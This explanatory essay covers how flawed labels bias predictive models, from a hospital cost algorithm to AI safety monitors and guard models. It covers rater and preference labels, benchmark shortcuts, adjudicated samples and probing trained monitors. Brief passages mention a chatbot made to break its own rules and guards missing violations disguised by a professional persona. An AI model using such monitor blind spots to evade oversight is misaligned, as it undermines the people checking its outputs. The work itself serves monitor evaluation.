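The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients between 2013 and 2015. The researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict, then compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

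Laboratory results showed the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had higher cholesterol and more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers used earlier clinical trials and long-term studies to calculate that the gap in blood sugar control alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

The researchers then simulated a fairer selection. At the 97th percentile cutoff, they replaced a White patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure measures the size of the disparity. A hospital could not reach it by retraining the algorithm, because the swaps use each patient's actual health in the coming year, which nobody knows at enrolment.

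### Accurate for cost, wrong for need

A score is *calibrated* across groups if people with the same score later have the same average outcome in every group. The algorithm was close to calibrated for cost, so an auditor who looked only at cost would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, costs in the following year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

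The disparity arose because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and time off work, to discrimination, and to lower trust in doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

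Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending for patients in one group and $1,600 in another. A perfect predictor of cost gives a score of $8,000 to a patient with four conditions in the first group and to a patient with five in the second. Better prediction of cost cannot close that gap, because the gap is part of what the algorithm is predicting. In symbols, with *R* for the score, *C* for cost, *H* for illness, and *B* and *W* for the two groups of patients:

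$$E[C \mid R, B] \approx E[C \mid R, W] \quad\text{but}\quad E[H \mid R, B] > E[H \mid R, W]$$

Simple averages would also have hidden the problem. Black patients in the study cost more than White patients overall ($8,442 against $7,540), and their average score was slightly higher (the 52nd percentile against the 50th). The algorithm therefore correctly ranked the sicker group higher, but by far too little, because Black patients had 58% more active illnesses and only 12% higher costs. Unlike in the complaints example, the difference was in the right direction, so the algorithm would have passed a test that checked only direction.

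### Changing the label

To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same data in the same way. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table uses data kept out of training to show what each model captured in the 3% of patients it scored highest.

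| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, and the differences in the middle columns are modest. A team could have defended any of the three labels as a sensible measure of who needs help. But the share of Black patients, who made up 12% of the sample, nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

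The researchers also contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the predictors and the training process but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

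Doctors had done little to correct the original scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on eligibility rules, such as which clinic a patient used, so these figures don't isolate the doctors' judgement, but they suggest that a hospital can't count on human review to correct a ranking based on the wrong label.

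### The target before the inputs

In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues distinguish two ways an algorithm can fail a group of people. It can estimate the right quantity but do so inaccurately for that group. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light absorbed by the skin, perform worse for Black patients, probably because their developers relied mostly on data from White patients. An algorithm can also estimate the wrong quantity, as the cost predictor did. The researchers call this *label-choice bias*, and they found it far more common than the first kind of failure in their work with hospitals, insurers and technology companies.

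Ordinary checks can reveal problems such as a shortage of Black patients in the training data or less accurate predictions for them. These checks don't detect a wrong target, because they all treat the label as the truth. To detect one, somebody has to state what the algorithm *should* predict (the *Playbook* calls this the "ideal target") and then find a way to measure it.

The *Playbook* turns the comparison from the 2019 study into a general test. An auditor sorts people by score, for instance into tenths, and plots each group's average for the ideal target within each tenth. If the lines separate, people with the same score have different needs, on average, depending on their group. *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, published by Brookings and written by the same team, points out that the test requires only the scores and some data on the outcome, so an auditor can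 run it without access to the model's internals.

Many organisations instead start by asking whether the algorithm should be allowed to use inputs such as race or postcode. Obermeyer and colleagues advise against this in the *Playbook*. Such inputs may help the algorithm predict the right target for everyone, and removing them does not prevent bias when the target is a biased proxy. The cost algorithm never used race, but it still accurately predicted the racial difference in costs from the rest of the claims data.

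In *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, Manski (2022) defends extra inputs more strongly. If a doctor knows the true risk of illness for every group of patients, however finely the groups are divided, then dividing them further can only help, because the doctor treats the new groups differently where their best treatments differ and otherwise treats them as before. On this view, removing race from a risk calculator would harm patients of all races. The argument depends on accurate estimates of illness, which a model trained on cost doesn't supply.

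### When an extra predictor makes decisions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues worked out what happens to Manski's conclusion when the label is a proxy. Let *Y* be the true outcome and *Y′* the proxy. Let *X* be the predictors already in the model and *Z* the one that a team is thinking of adding. The larger model predicts $\hat{Y}_{X,Z} = E[Y' \mid X, Z]$ and the smaller one predicts $\hat{Y}_X = E[Y' \mid X]$, so each predicts the proxy as well as its inputs allow. Their theorem, slightly rearranged, gives the difference between the two models' squared errors on the *true* outcome:

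$$E[(\hat{Y}_{X,Z}-Y)^2]-E[(\hat{Y}_X-Y)^2] = E[\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z}\mid X)] - 2\,E[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z},Y\mid X)]$$

The first term on the right, which is never negative, measures how much the new predictor changes the predictions for people who are otherwise alike. The second term measures whether those changes follow the true values. If they go in the opposite direction or are unrelated to the true values, the right side is positive and the larger model is worse.

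When the prediction is linear in a single *Z*, the theorem gives the condition described earlier: leave *Z* out if, among otherwise similar people, it rises with the proxy but falls with the truth, or the reverse. In symbols:

$$\mathrm{sign}\big(E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z\mid X)]\big) = -\,\mathrm{sign}\big(E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y',Z\mid X)]\big)$$

Leaving *Z* out is also better if it has no relationship with the truth at all but does change the predictions.

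The formula implies that adding a predictor can make predictions worse even when its weight has the correct sign. Suppose that among otherwise similar people, one more unit of *Z* raises the true outcome by *d* and the proxy by a larger amount, *c*, on the same scale. The right side is then proportional to *c*(*c* − 2*d*), so adding *Z* makes the predictions worse whenever *c* is more than twice *d*. A team that checks only the signs of the weights would miss this problem.

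A team can calculate the relationship between *Z* and the proxy from its own data. The relationship between *Z* and the true outcome is harder to calculate because the true outcome is usually missing. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony arrests and had records of later arrests but not of later crimes, so they simulated the crimes under a range of assumptions about how neighbourhood relates to offending. The model without neighbourhood was better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and worse when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

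Health care allowed a more direct test, because the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released include both costs and illness. To protect patients, the released records are synthetic, with statistical patterns modeled on the real ones. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models on these records to predict future cost. One used 150 predictors covering current health, past costs, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The researchers then ranked patients by each model's score and counted how many of the top-ranked patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

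The smaller model found more of these high-needs patients and enrolled more Black patients at every programme size tested, up to about 20,000 places. Both models were trained to predict the same faulty label, cost, but the smaller one had no data on past spending and had to rely on signs of illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues plot the gain but don't state its size. They also removed 22 predictors at once, so the test doesn't show which of them caused the harm.

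This result qualifies the *Playbook*'s claim that a model trained on a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs. The smaller model still predicted the wrong thing, but it chose patients better. A team that has to use a proxy label therefore has reason to examine the inputs too, especially those that explain how a case came to be *recorded*. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues still call collecting the true label the most direct solution. If collecting it for everyone is too expensive, they suggest collecting it for a small subset, which can show which inputs help even if it is too small to train on.

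### What would have happened without treatment

Chronic conditions are a better measure of need than cost is, but the records still show only what happened to patients under the care they received. Tal (2023) argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that this leaves an error that better labels alone cannot remove. A doctor deciding whom to treat wants to know how each patient would do if all received the same care, or none. But the care patients actually received depended on their age, symptoms, history and access to a hospital. Tal calls the mismatch between what the labels record and what the decision-maker wants to know *target specification bias*.

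Tal's main example is the pneumonia patients with asthma. Nothing suggests that anyone miscounted the deaths. But to collect labels that showed these patients' risk without intensive care, hospitals would have had to withhold that care from them.

Tal looks for a remedy in metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory has. Physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from that ideal, and they include the uncertainty when they calibrate other clocks against it. Medical models look more accurate than they are when developers judge them only by agreement with their labels. Developers could instead follow the physicists' approach by estimating how far the labels depart from the outcome doctors want to predict and including that gap when they report accuracy.

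The care programme has a similar gap. Ideally it would enrol the patients who would benefit most, which depends on what the programme would change for them. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems avoid estimating this by assuming that the sickest patients benefit most. Even a perfect prediction of illness would select the right patients only if that assumption holds. Counts of chronic conditions also have some of the same bias as costs, since a patient has to see a doctor to receive a diagnosis. The researchers therefore also checked blood pressure and laboratory results, though these too exist only for patients who came in.

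The objection is stronger the more treatment has already changed the outcomes. Treatment made high-risk asthmatics appear low-risk, so better records of deaths would not have helped. In the cost study, the researchers tested for and ruled out a large effect of the care programme itself on the health measures, so replacing cost with illness was a clear improvement, even though illness was not the ideal target.

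### Finding distorted labels in small samples

The comparison at equal scores requires a measure of the ideal target. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, introduced AEquity, a method that instead looks for distorted labels by examining the people who receive them. The researchers train an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it, on samples of increasing size from one group of patients with a given label. They use how quickly its errors fall to estimate how many examples it needs to learn what those patients are like. They then do the same for another group with that label.

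If the label means the same thing in both groups, the two estimates should be similar. A large difference suggests that "high risk" refers to different kinds of patients in the two groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found such a difference between groups among patients with high predicted costs.

Gulamali and colleagues tried AEquity on 1,024 patients from the same health-care data, 3% of the total, half of them Black and half White. When they defined high risk by total cost, AEquity's estimates for high-risk patients in the two groups differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. When they defined high risk by chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.04 to 0.16). The results from this small sample therefore supported using chronic conditions as the label, which the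 original study had also preferred.

Among low-risk patients, the groups differed significantly under all three labels, though least under chronic conditions. The researchers suggest that other kinds of bias may remain there. AEquity cannot identify the cause of a difference, which might have nothing to do with faulty labelling. A small difference is only weak reassurance, because a label that selected similar patients of both races for some irrelevant reason would also produce one.

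The health-care test was favourable because the researchers already knew which labels were distorted. They did not look for distorted labels in their chest X-ray data because they had no better labels to compare with. AEquity may help a team choose among several candidate labels or decide which one to investigate first, but someone must still examine cases and say what the right answer was.

### From hospital records to AI safety labels

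The arithmetic of the cost study also applies to safety monitors. A monitor can be calibrated for upheld complaints and still give vulnerable users scores that are too low. The study's comparison of groups at equal scores works even for a guard model whose weights nobody can interpret. The team takes conversations with similar scores, has people judge whether each ended in harm, and compares the groups' harm rates. A small sample is enough to reveal a large gap. If the true harm rates were 30% and 10%, judging 100 random conversations from each group would measure the 20-point gap to within about 11 points.

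Another case from the *Playbook* applies to conversations that nobody reviewed. A health organisation wanted to find people with high blood sugar. It trained its model only on patients who had taken a blood sugar test, used it to score everyone else, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients at highest risk. The usual method trains a model on all patients and in effect counts those without a test result as healthy, even though some have no result because they can't get to a doctor. A safety team that labels every conversation without a complaint "safe" makes the same mistake.

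Obermeyer and colleagues could measure need from diagnoses and laboratory results already in the same patients' records, and the manufacturer could retrain its algorithm on a new label without collecting more data. Having these records is the hospital's biggest advantage, and the one a chatbot company is least likely to share. A chatbot's logs usually stop when the user closes the window, so they don't record any harm that follows.

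Teams that monitor AI agents may, like the hospital, already have the data for a better label. System logs may show whether an agent deleted a file or spent more than its budget, even if nobody complained. A team should therefore search its logs for a better label before paying people to create one.

The *Playbook* offers a partial model, from emergency medicine, for cases where the records contain no ready-made measure. Hospitals usually rank arriving patients with an index that depends partly on how many resources each is likely to use. To check this index, the researchers asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss, then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes in the records. The index caught critical conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients. A safety team can write a similar list of harms, but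 will often have no laboratory result to check it against. People then have to read the conversations and apply the list themselves, and their answers are also labels, which can be wrong more often for some users than for others.

The hospital also recorded race separately from the algorithm's inputs, so the researchers could divide patients into groups reliably. A chatbot company may know that a user is vulnerable only if the user mentions it. Vulnerable users who don't mention it end up in the comparison group and raise its harm rate, which makes the measured gap smaller than the real one.

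## What safety labels record, and how to check them before training

Raters who label conversations answer a specific question about a selected set of cases. If the question or the selection differs from what the safety policy needs, a monitor trained on their labels will learn the wrong thing, even if the raters were careful. A team can find this problem before training by tracing how the labels were produced and rereading a sample of the cases.

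### Asking about facts or about the rule

Many policies name features that make a reply unsafe, such as a threat or an insult. One way to label replies under such a policy is to ask raters whether each feature is present and let software apply the policy. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this method gives the same result as asking people directly whether something breaks the rule.

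The researchers wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each code banned three features, and any one of them broke the code. The pet code, for example, banned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code, the researchers gathered 2,000 photos or comments. Twenty people per item said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. Another twenty read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

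The answers of people who were asked only about features implied more violations, although the two procedures should logically agree. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The gap was largest where the facts were debatable. Among meals whose features divided the raters, 63% received significantly different verdicts from the two groups.

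Some of this gap could come from errors adding up across features. If raters wrongly answer "yes" 5% of the time for each of three absent features, 14% of harmless items will count as violations. But for 11 of the 12 features, people who were judging the rule were also less likely to say that the feature itself was present. Telling the feature raters the purpose of the judgement, such as assessing clothes for an office, did not close the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" accuses somebody of breaking a rule.

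The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgements of the rule. Classifiers trained on the feature answers raised more false alarms. They lost about as much accuracy as they would have from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For the forum comments, a larger language model improved accuracy by 2.1 points, while switching to direct rule judgements improved it by 5.5.

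Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that judging a violation is holistic and doesn't divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule. This counts against hand-built rules too. The rule "Flag the reply if it names a drug dose or urges secrecy" has the same form as their codes. Those codes left nothing out, since the three features were the whole rule. The mismatch came from where people set the threshold for words such as "large".

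The objection has limits. The researchers treated the direct judgements as correct because they wanted to reproduce human judgement. A safety team may prefer the stricter, literal reading, especially if its monitor only sends conversations to a reviewer and doesn't block them. The researchers also chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary traffic. A team that builds a rule from factual signals can still allow for the problem by collecting direct judgements on some cases and using them to set the threshold for each signal.

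### What individual raters respond to

Even when all raters get the same instructions, some answer a different question. Oesterling and colleagues built readable models of individual raters that can be used to detect this from the labels alone.

The researchers had GPT-4o pick out safety-relevant words and phrases from BeaverTails, a widely used dataset of chatbot answers labelled safe or unsafe. They removed near-duplicates and grouped the rest into concepts, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". An embedding model then marked which concepts each text contained, about ten on average. For each rater, the researchers fitted a regression without negative weights or a list of rules joined by OR, each made of concepts joined by AND. The regression for GPT-4o's own ratings gave "weaponry" a weight of 1.33 and "substances" 1.19. One of the rules for GPT-4o was "negotiation AND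 drug acquisition".

The researchers validated the method in three ways:

- **Prediction.** The readable models reproduced 71–83% of the labels that five language models gave to texts kept out of training.
- **Known differences.** The researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The first copy's readable model relied on drug concepts and the second's on weapon concepts, as they should.
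- **Edits.** GPT-4o rewrote unsafe texts to change the readable model's verdict, and the researchers checked whether the original rater changed its verdict as well. It did in a majority of cases. Some rewrites merely added a note that the text was fictional, so this test was imperfect.

Oesterling and colleagues then studied human raters using the DICES dataset, in which 123 people were each asked to judge whether the chatbot's *reply* was safe in the same 350 conversations. Safety experts had supplied a reference answer for each conversation, and the researchers compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the experts' answers. Some raters had judged the whole exchange instead, marking conversations unsafe whenever the user wrote something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely.

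For the companion chatbot, this mistake would increase the weight on vulnerability. Conversations in which a user mentions self-harm would look unsafe to these raters, however well the chatbot responded. The resulting monitor would pass a test of the direction criterion, but it would fill the review queue with good replies to people in distress.

Other raters in DICES understood the task but disagreed with the experts about which replies are safe. Some wanted the chatbot to refuse or correct a harmful remark, and marked it down for changing the subject. Others objected to friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The policy was unclear on both points and needs clarifying, whereas raters who judged the wrong text need better instructions.

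Some disagreements seem to reflect different values. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly, then moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call the response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. A majority vote settles such cases without anyone deciding whose view the policy should follow. The readable models can't settle that question, because they show what raters react to but not why.

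These models also can't show that a criterion is reversed. Their weights can't be negative, so a signal that makes raters *less* likely to choose "unsafe" gets a weight of zero. Fitted to the complaint labels with vulnerability as the only signal, such a model would give vulnerability a weight of zero, as if it were unrelated to complaints, while an ordinary regression gives it −0.31. A team looking for reversed criteria should therefore fit both this kind of model and an ordinary regression.

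The models can also reveal labels that depend on a text's topic rather than on what the text says about it. On the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails, the regression reproduced 90% of the dataset's labels using only the concepts each text mentioned. *CourtGuard* (2026), which introduces a system for checking text against a written policy, reports that some harmless BeaverTails answers were labeled unsafe, apparently because they touched on sensitive topics. It also reports that raters for another dataset, HarmBench, missed violations disguised by a professional persona. This audit used the system's own verdicts as the reference, so its examples are better evidence that such errors exist than of how common they are.

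### Preferences as safety labels

Developers often also have labels that record which of two answers someone preferred. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) found that even experts' preferences are an unreliable substitute for safety ratings. The study used 26,804 votes by more than 700 clinicians, who compared pairs of chatbot answers to medical questions without knowing which model had written each answer. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness.

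The researchers measured how well different features predicted the vote in 5,168 comparisons with complete ratings. Their measure is 0 if the features don't help and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, slightly more than the 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness. Whether an answer refused the request or referred the patient elsewhere made almost no difference.

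All the features together reached only 0.731, so the two groups overlap heavily, presumably because clear and complete answers are often accurate too. The same clinician gave all the ratings, and a good overall impression may have raised every score. In medicine, completeness can also affect safety, for instance when an answer leaves out a warning sign. So the two figures being nearly equal doesn't mean that half of each vote was about presentation.

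Clinicians chose the answer with the worse harmlessness score in only 4% of votes. In another 42%, the two answers had equal scores, so the choice must have depended on something else. About a fifth of votes went to an answer with no advantage on any of the safety criteria. A monitor trained to treat "preferred" as "safe" will therefore get many labels that carry no information about safety, and it may learn to treat length as a sign of safety.

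Ordinary users' votes can contradict a safety criterion. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method for describing which preferences a dataset can measure and which ones its raters actually express. A dataset in which both answers are always harmless, for example, can't show how raters treat dangerous ones. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples made models trained on the data substantially safer.

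Users' reactions during a conversation have the same weakness. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real log in which a user responds positively after getting a chatbot to break its own rules. A company that counted such reactions as "no harm done" would be relying on the person who wanted the harmful answer to judge whether it was acceptable.

### Labels that follow the source of an example

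Even if every label is correct, a monitor can learn the wrong thing when the safe and unsafe examples come from different sources. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) looked for this problem in six benchmarks of *situational safety*, where the danger depends on the scene. For example, keeping a bonfire going is routine in a fire pit but dangerous beside trees. Each case pairs a picture with a request, and a model has to decide whether going ahead is safe.

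In the chat part of the MSSBench benchmark, a rule that labels a case unsafe whenever the image's longer side exceeds 640 pixels gets 82.3% of the 1,200 labels right. The rule ignores the image's content, but it works because the safe images came from a standard photo collection and the unsafe ones from the web. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better, with 88.4%.

Barrios and Barrios found that other benchmarks had different shortcuts. In HoliSafe, one model reached an AUROC of 0.914 from the request alone, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model understands the picture. MOSSBench puts all its safe items in one category and its unsafe items in another, so the category determines the label. They found no such cue in VSCBench.

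The two models that ranked the MSSBench scenes best were not relying on image size, since their rankings hardly changed when the researchers put every picture on a canvas of the same size. But the researchers had not trained those models on the benchmark. Training a monitor on labels like these would reward it for learning the shortcut, and testing it on more examples from the same two sources would not reveal the problem. The researchers released 88 matched pairs of scenes on which the size rule is no better than chance, though other differences between the two sources may remain.

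*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) calls labels *provenance-inherited* when somebody assigned them based on how an example was generated, without reading the example. If a developer asks a language model for 10,000 dangerous prompts and 10,000 harmless ones, each prompt usually gets its label from the request that produced it. Even correct labels of this kind can be useless for testing a monitor, because the two batches may differ in tone or punctuation as well as in danger. Auditing the monitor more thoroughly doesn't help, because the fault is in the labels used to judge it.

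*HaloGuard 1.0* describes an attempt to prevent this while generating training data. Each harmful subcategory was paired with a harmless one on the same topic, with similar vocabulary but a different intent. Every language appeared on both sides, so that writing in Hindi, for example, would not predict the label. A team can check existing data with little compute by training a small classifier on features that shouldn't determine the label, such as length, formatting and file type. If the classifier does much better than chance, the team needs to find out why.

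### Tracing where the labels came from

Before reading any cases, a team should know who or what labeled each one, what question the labeler was answering, and how the cases reached the labeler.

Language models increasingly write safety labels. GPT-4 labelled WildGuard's training data, according to *GSPR* (2025), and people audited 500 of its labels. *BabelSafe* (2026) uses the majority vote of five language models as its ground truth, and human raters agreed with that vote 81.6% of the time on average. Some datasets, such as Aegis 2.0, mix human and model labels. Aegis 2.0 records the source of each label, so *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) could use only the model labels in its main analysis of that dataset, alongside two other datasets with human labels.

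A dataset described as "human-annotated" may include labels that no person checked. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for a benchmark of 32,460 items from nine older datasets. Three language models relabelled every item, and where all three agreed, their answer became the label. People decided only the remaining 12,327 items, or 38%. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but if all three models make the same mistake on an item, no person will see it. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) describes a safer variant, in which experts also inspect a sample of the items the models agreed on.

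The exact wording of the question matters because of the effects that Balagopalan and Oesterling found. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, reviewers had to decide whether the *response* crossed the policy's boundary, regardless of the risk in the user's query. Older datasets often left more to the labelers' judgment. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that its crowdworkers largely used their own intuitions about what "harmful" meant. Roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data, so the labels mostly reflect that small group's intuitions.

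How conversations were selected for review is the easiest part to overlook. The companion chatbot's staff decided whether to uphold each complaint, so they labeled only conversations whose users had complained. A label of 0 therefore means either that staff read the conversation and rejected the complaint or that nobody read it. A team that separates these two groups will probably find that most of its "safe" examples were never read.

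### Adjudicating a sample

Tracing shows where labels could go wrong, but not how often they do. To find that out, people have to judge some of the cases again, carefully and against the written criterion, which produces an *adjudicated sample*.

The reviewers should work independently, without knowing the existing label or the monitor's score. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) describes such a protocol, in which three experts saw the prompt, the conversation, the response and the relevant part of the policy, but not the automated verdicts or one another's answers. All three agreed on 97.88% of cases before discussing the rest. Such high agreement means that the experts understood the policy in the same way, which they could do even if the policy had left something out.

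For the companion chatbot, the question should be whether the replies harmed or endangered the user, with the policy's definition of harm attached. Reviewers can list the features that led to their answer afterwards. Suppose the team draws 200 conversations at random from each group and the reviewers judge them correctly. On average, they would find:

| | Vulnerable users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
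| Conversations read | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful, according to the reviewers | 60 | 20 |
| Labelled 1 in the complaint records | 12 | 16 |
| Harmful but labelled 0 | 48 | 4 |

The harm rates are 30% and 10%, a gap of 20 percentage points. The standard error of that gap, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200} + \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{200}} \approx 0.039$$

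or about 4 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 12 to 28 points, well clear of zero. The recorded labels point the other way, with 6% for vulnerable users and 8% for everyone else. At five minutes per conversation, each reviewer needs about 33 hours to read all 400, and the team learns that the labels reverse its criterion before it has trained a model.

The sample also explains the reversal. Complaints recorded 12 of the 60 harms to vulnerable users and 16 of the 20 harms to others. With so few harms, these recording rates are rough, and could be about 12% to 32% for vulnerable users and about 60% to 90% for others. But the ranges don't overlap, so the team can be fairly confident that complaints record a much smaller share of the harms to vulnerable users.

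A single figure for label quality would have hidden all this. Across the 10,000 conversations, the complaint labels match what happened 93.6% of the time, because most conversations are harmless and have no complaint. They match 76% of the time for vulnerable users and 98% for everyone else. The audit of WildGuard's labels found over 90% agreement on whether prompts were safe, which is reassuring about the labels overall but can't rule out a reversal for one kind of user. An audit has to report agreement separately for every group or signal that a criterion mentions.

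The check also depends on how the team draws the sample. If reviewers reread only the 760 upheld complaints, they will find no errors, because all of those conversations involved harm. If the team draws 400 conversations at random without regard to group, only about 80 will involve vulnerable users, and the standard error will rise from 3.9 to 5.4 points.

Rereading only the cases where a trained monitor disagrees with its labels is an efficient way to find mistakes, but a poor way to estimate how common they are. On one image benchmark, 67% of the pictures that all 66 classifiers got wrong had the wrong label, according to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026). HaloGuard's developers adjudicated their guard's remaining failures and concluded that most of the harmful prompts it had apparently missed were benchmark errors. They may well be right, but this kind of check can only improve the guard's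 score, because nobody rereads the cases where the guard and the label are both wrong. A monitor that has learned the complaint labels would agree with them about the conversations that the team most needs to reread.

Rarer harms need larger samples. If the true rates were 3% and 1%, 200 conversations per group would contain about six harms and two, and the 2-point gap would have a standard error of 1.4 points. The team would need about 800 conversations per group to halve that error. It could instead read more of the conversations that look risky and give them proportionally less weight in the estimate, as long as every conversation has a known chance of selection.

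Reviewers make mistakes too. If they miss 10% of harms and wrongly flag 5% of harmless conversations in both groups, the expected gap shrinks from 20 points to 17 but keeps its direction. Mistakes that depend on the group are more serious. Suppose reviewers, like some DICES raters, mark harmless conversations as harmful because the user was in distress, and do this for a fifth of the harmless conversations with vulnerable users. The measured harm rate for vulnerable users then rises from 30% to 44%, and the gap from 20 points to 34. The team can't hide the group from reviewers, because the disclosure is part of the conversation, but it can ask them to copy out the part of the reply that caused the harm or name what the reply should have included.

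## Testing whether a trained monitor follows its stated rule

Good labels make it possible for a monitor to learn a criterion, but they don't guarantee that it will. Accuracy on held-out cases can't show whether it did. The labels on those cases share the training labels' faults, and even on an adjudicated sample, a monitor can get the right answers by using a shortcut instead of the rule.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, an audit published in August 2026, tested how easily a detector can score well without applying the rule. The researchers fitted bag-of-words models, which count the words in a text and ignore their order, to seven public benchmarks for rule compliance. On four of them, these models did so well that a high score is no evidence that a detector applies the rule. A model given only the conversations in DynaBench, without the policies, reached an AUROC of 0.982. In SafePyramid,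 the text of the rule alone was enough for an AUROC above 0.90. Human experts had labelled AIReg-Bench, yet word counts still reached 0.957, apparently because compliant and non-compliant documents differed in style.

A team therefore has to look inside the monitor, or change its input in controlled ways and see what happens to the verdict.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
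| Read the weights | Whether a named signal has the intended sign | How the signal behaves when others change with it |
| Change one signal and hold the rest | Whether that signal moves the score the right way | Whether the monitor uses the written rule |
| Delete, swap or reverse the written rule | Whether verdicts depend on the rule | Whether the monitor applies the rule to the case or only reacts to strict wording |
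| Cross two rules with two scenarios | Whether the monitor combines the rule with the case | How accurate the monitor is on ordinary traffic |
| Compare with a bag-of-words model | Whether a good test score requires more than word counts | What else the monitor uses |

### Reading the weights

Checking the sign of each weight is easy when a monitor has a few named signals, and a similar check is possible in some larger models. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model, which scores chatbot answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. A second network breaks the model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once, and the score is a weighted sum of those features. A feature for harmful advice has a weight of −0.00088 and one for ethical considerations has a weight of +0.00071, so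 the first lowers an answer's score and the second raises it, as a safety team would want.

The weights also affect scores as expected. When the researchers multiplied the weight of one safety feature, safe answers to safety questions scored higher and other scores hardly changed.

The feature names are less reliable than the weights. GPT-4o wrote the names from texts in which each feature was active. One feature that it described as derogatory, offensive or illegal was also active on a mild joke about sausages. A reviewer who checks the signs of the weights against these names should also read some of the underlying texts.

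The reviewer also has to know whether a high score means compliance or violation. The probe in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* gives high scores to compliant cases, while most guards give them to violations. An automatic check caught a reversed sign during development. Scoring a few obvious violations first prevents this mistake.

### Changing one signal

For a model with no readable weights, a team can use the edit test, for example by adding a disclosure of self-harm to 500 randomly chosen conversations and scoring them again. If no score falls, the disclosure probably lowers the score in fewer than 0.6% of all conversations, because at that rate a sample of 500 would include no lowered scores only 5% of the time.

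Paired cases can also reveal a weakness that doesn't show up on ordinary test data. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built activation probes for five language models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests for each model. The probes separated the two classes almost perfectly on ordinary test data, with AUROCs of 0.996 or more. AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on 70 pairs, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar form.

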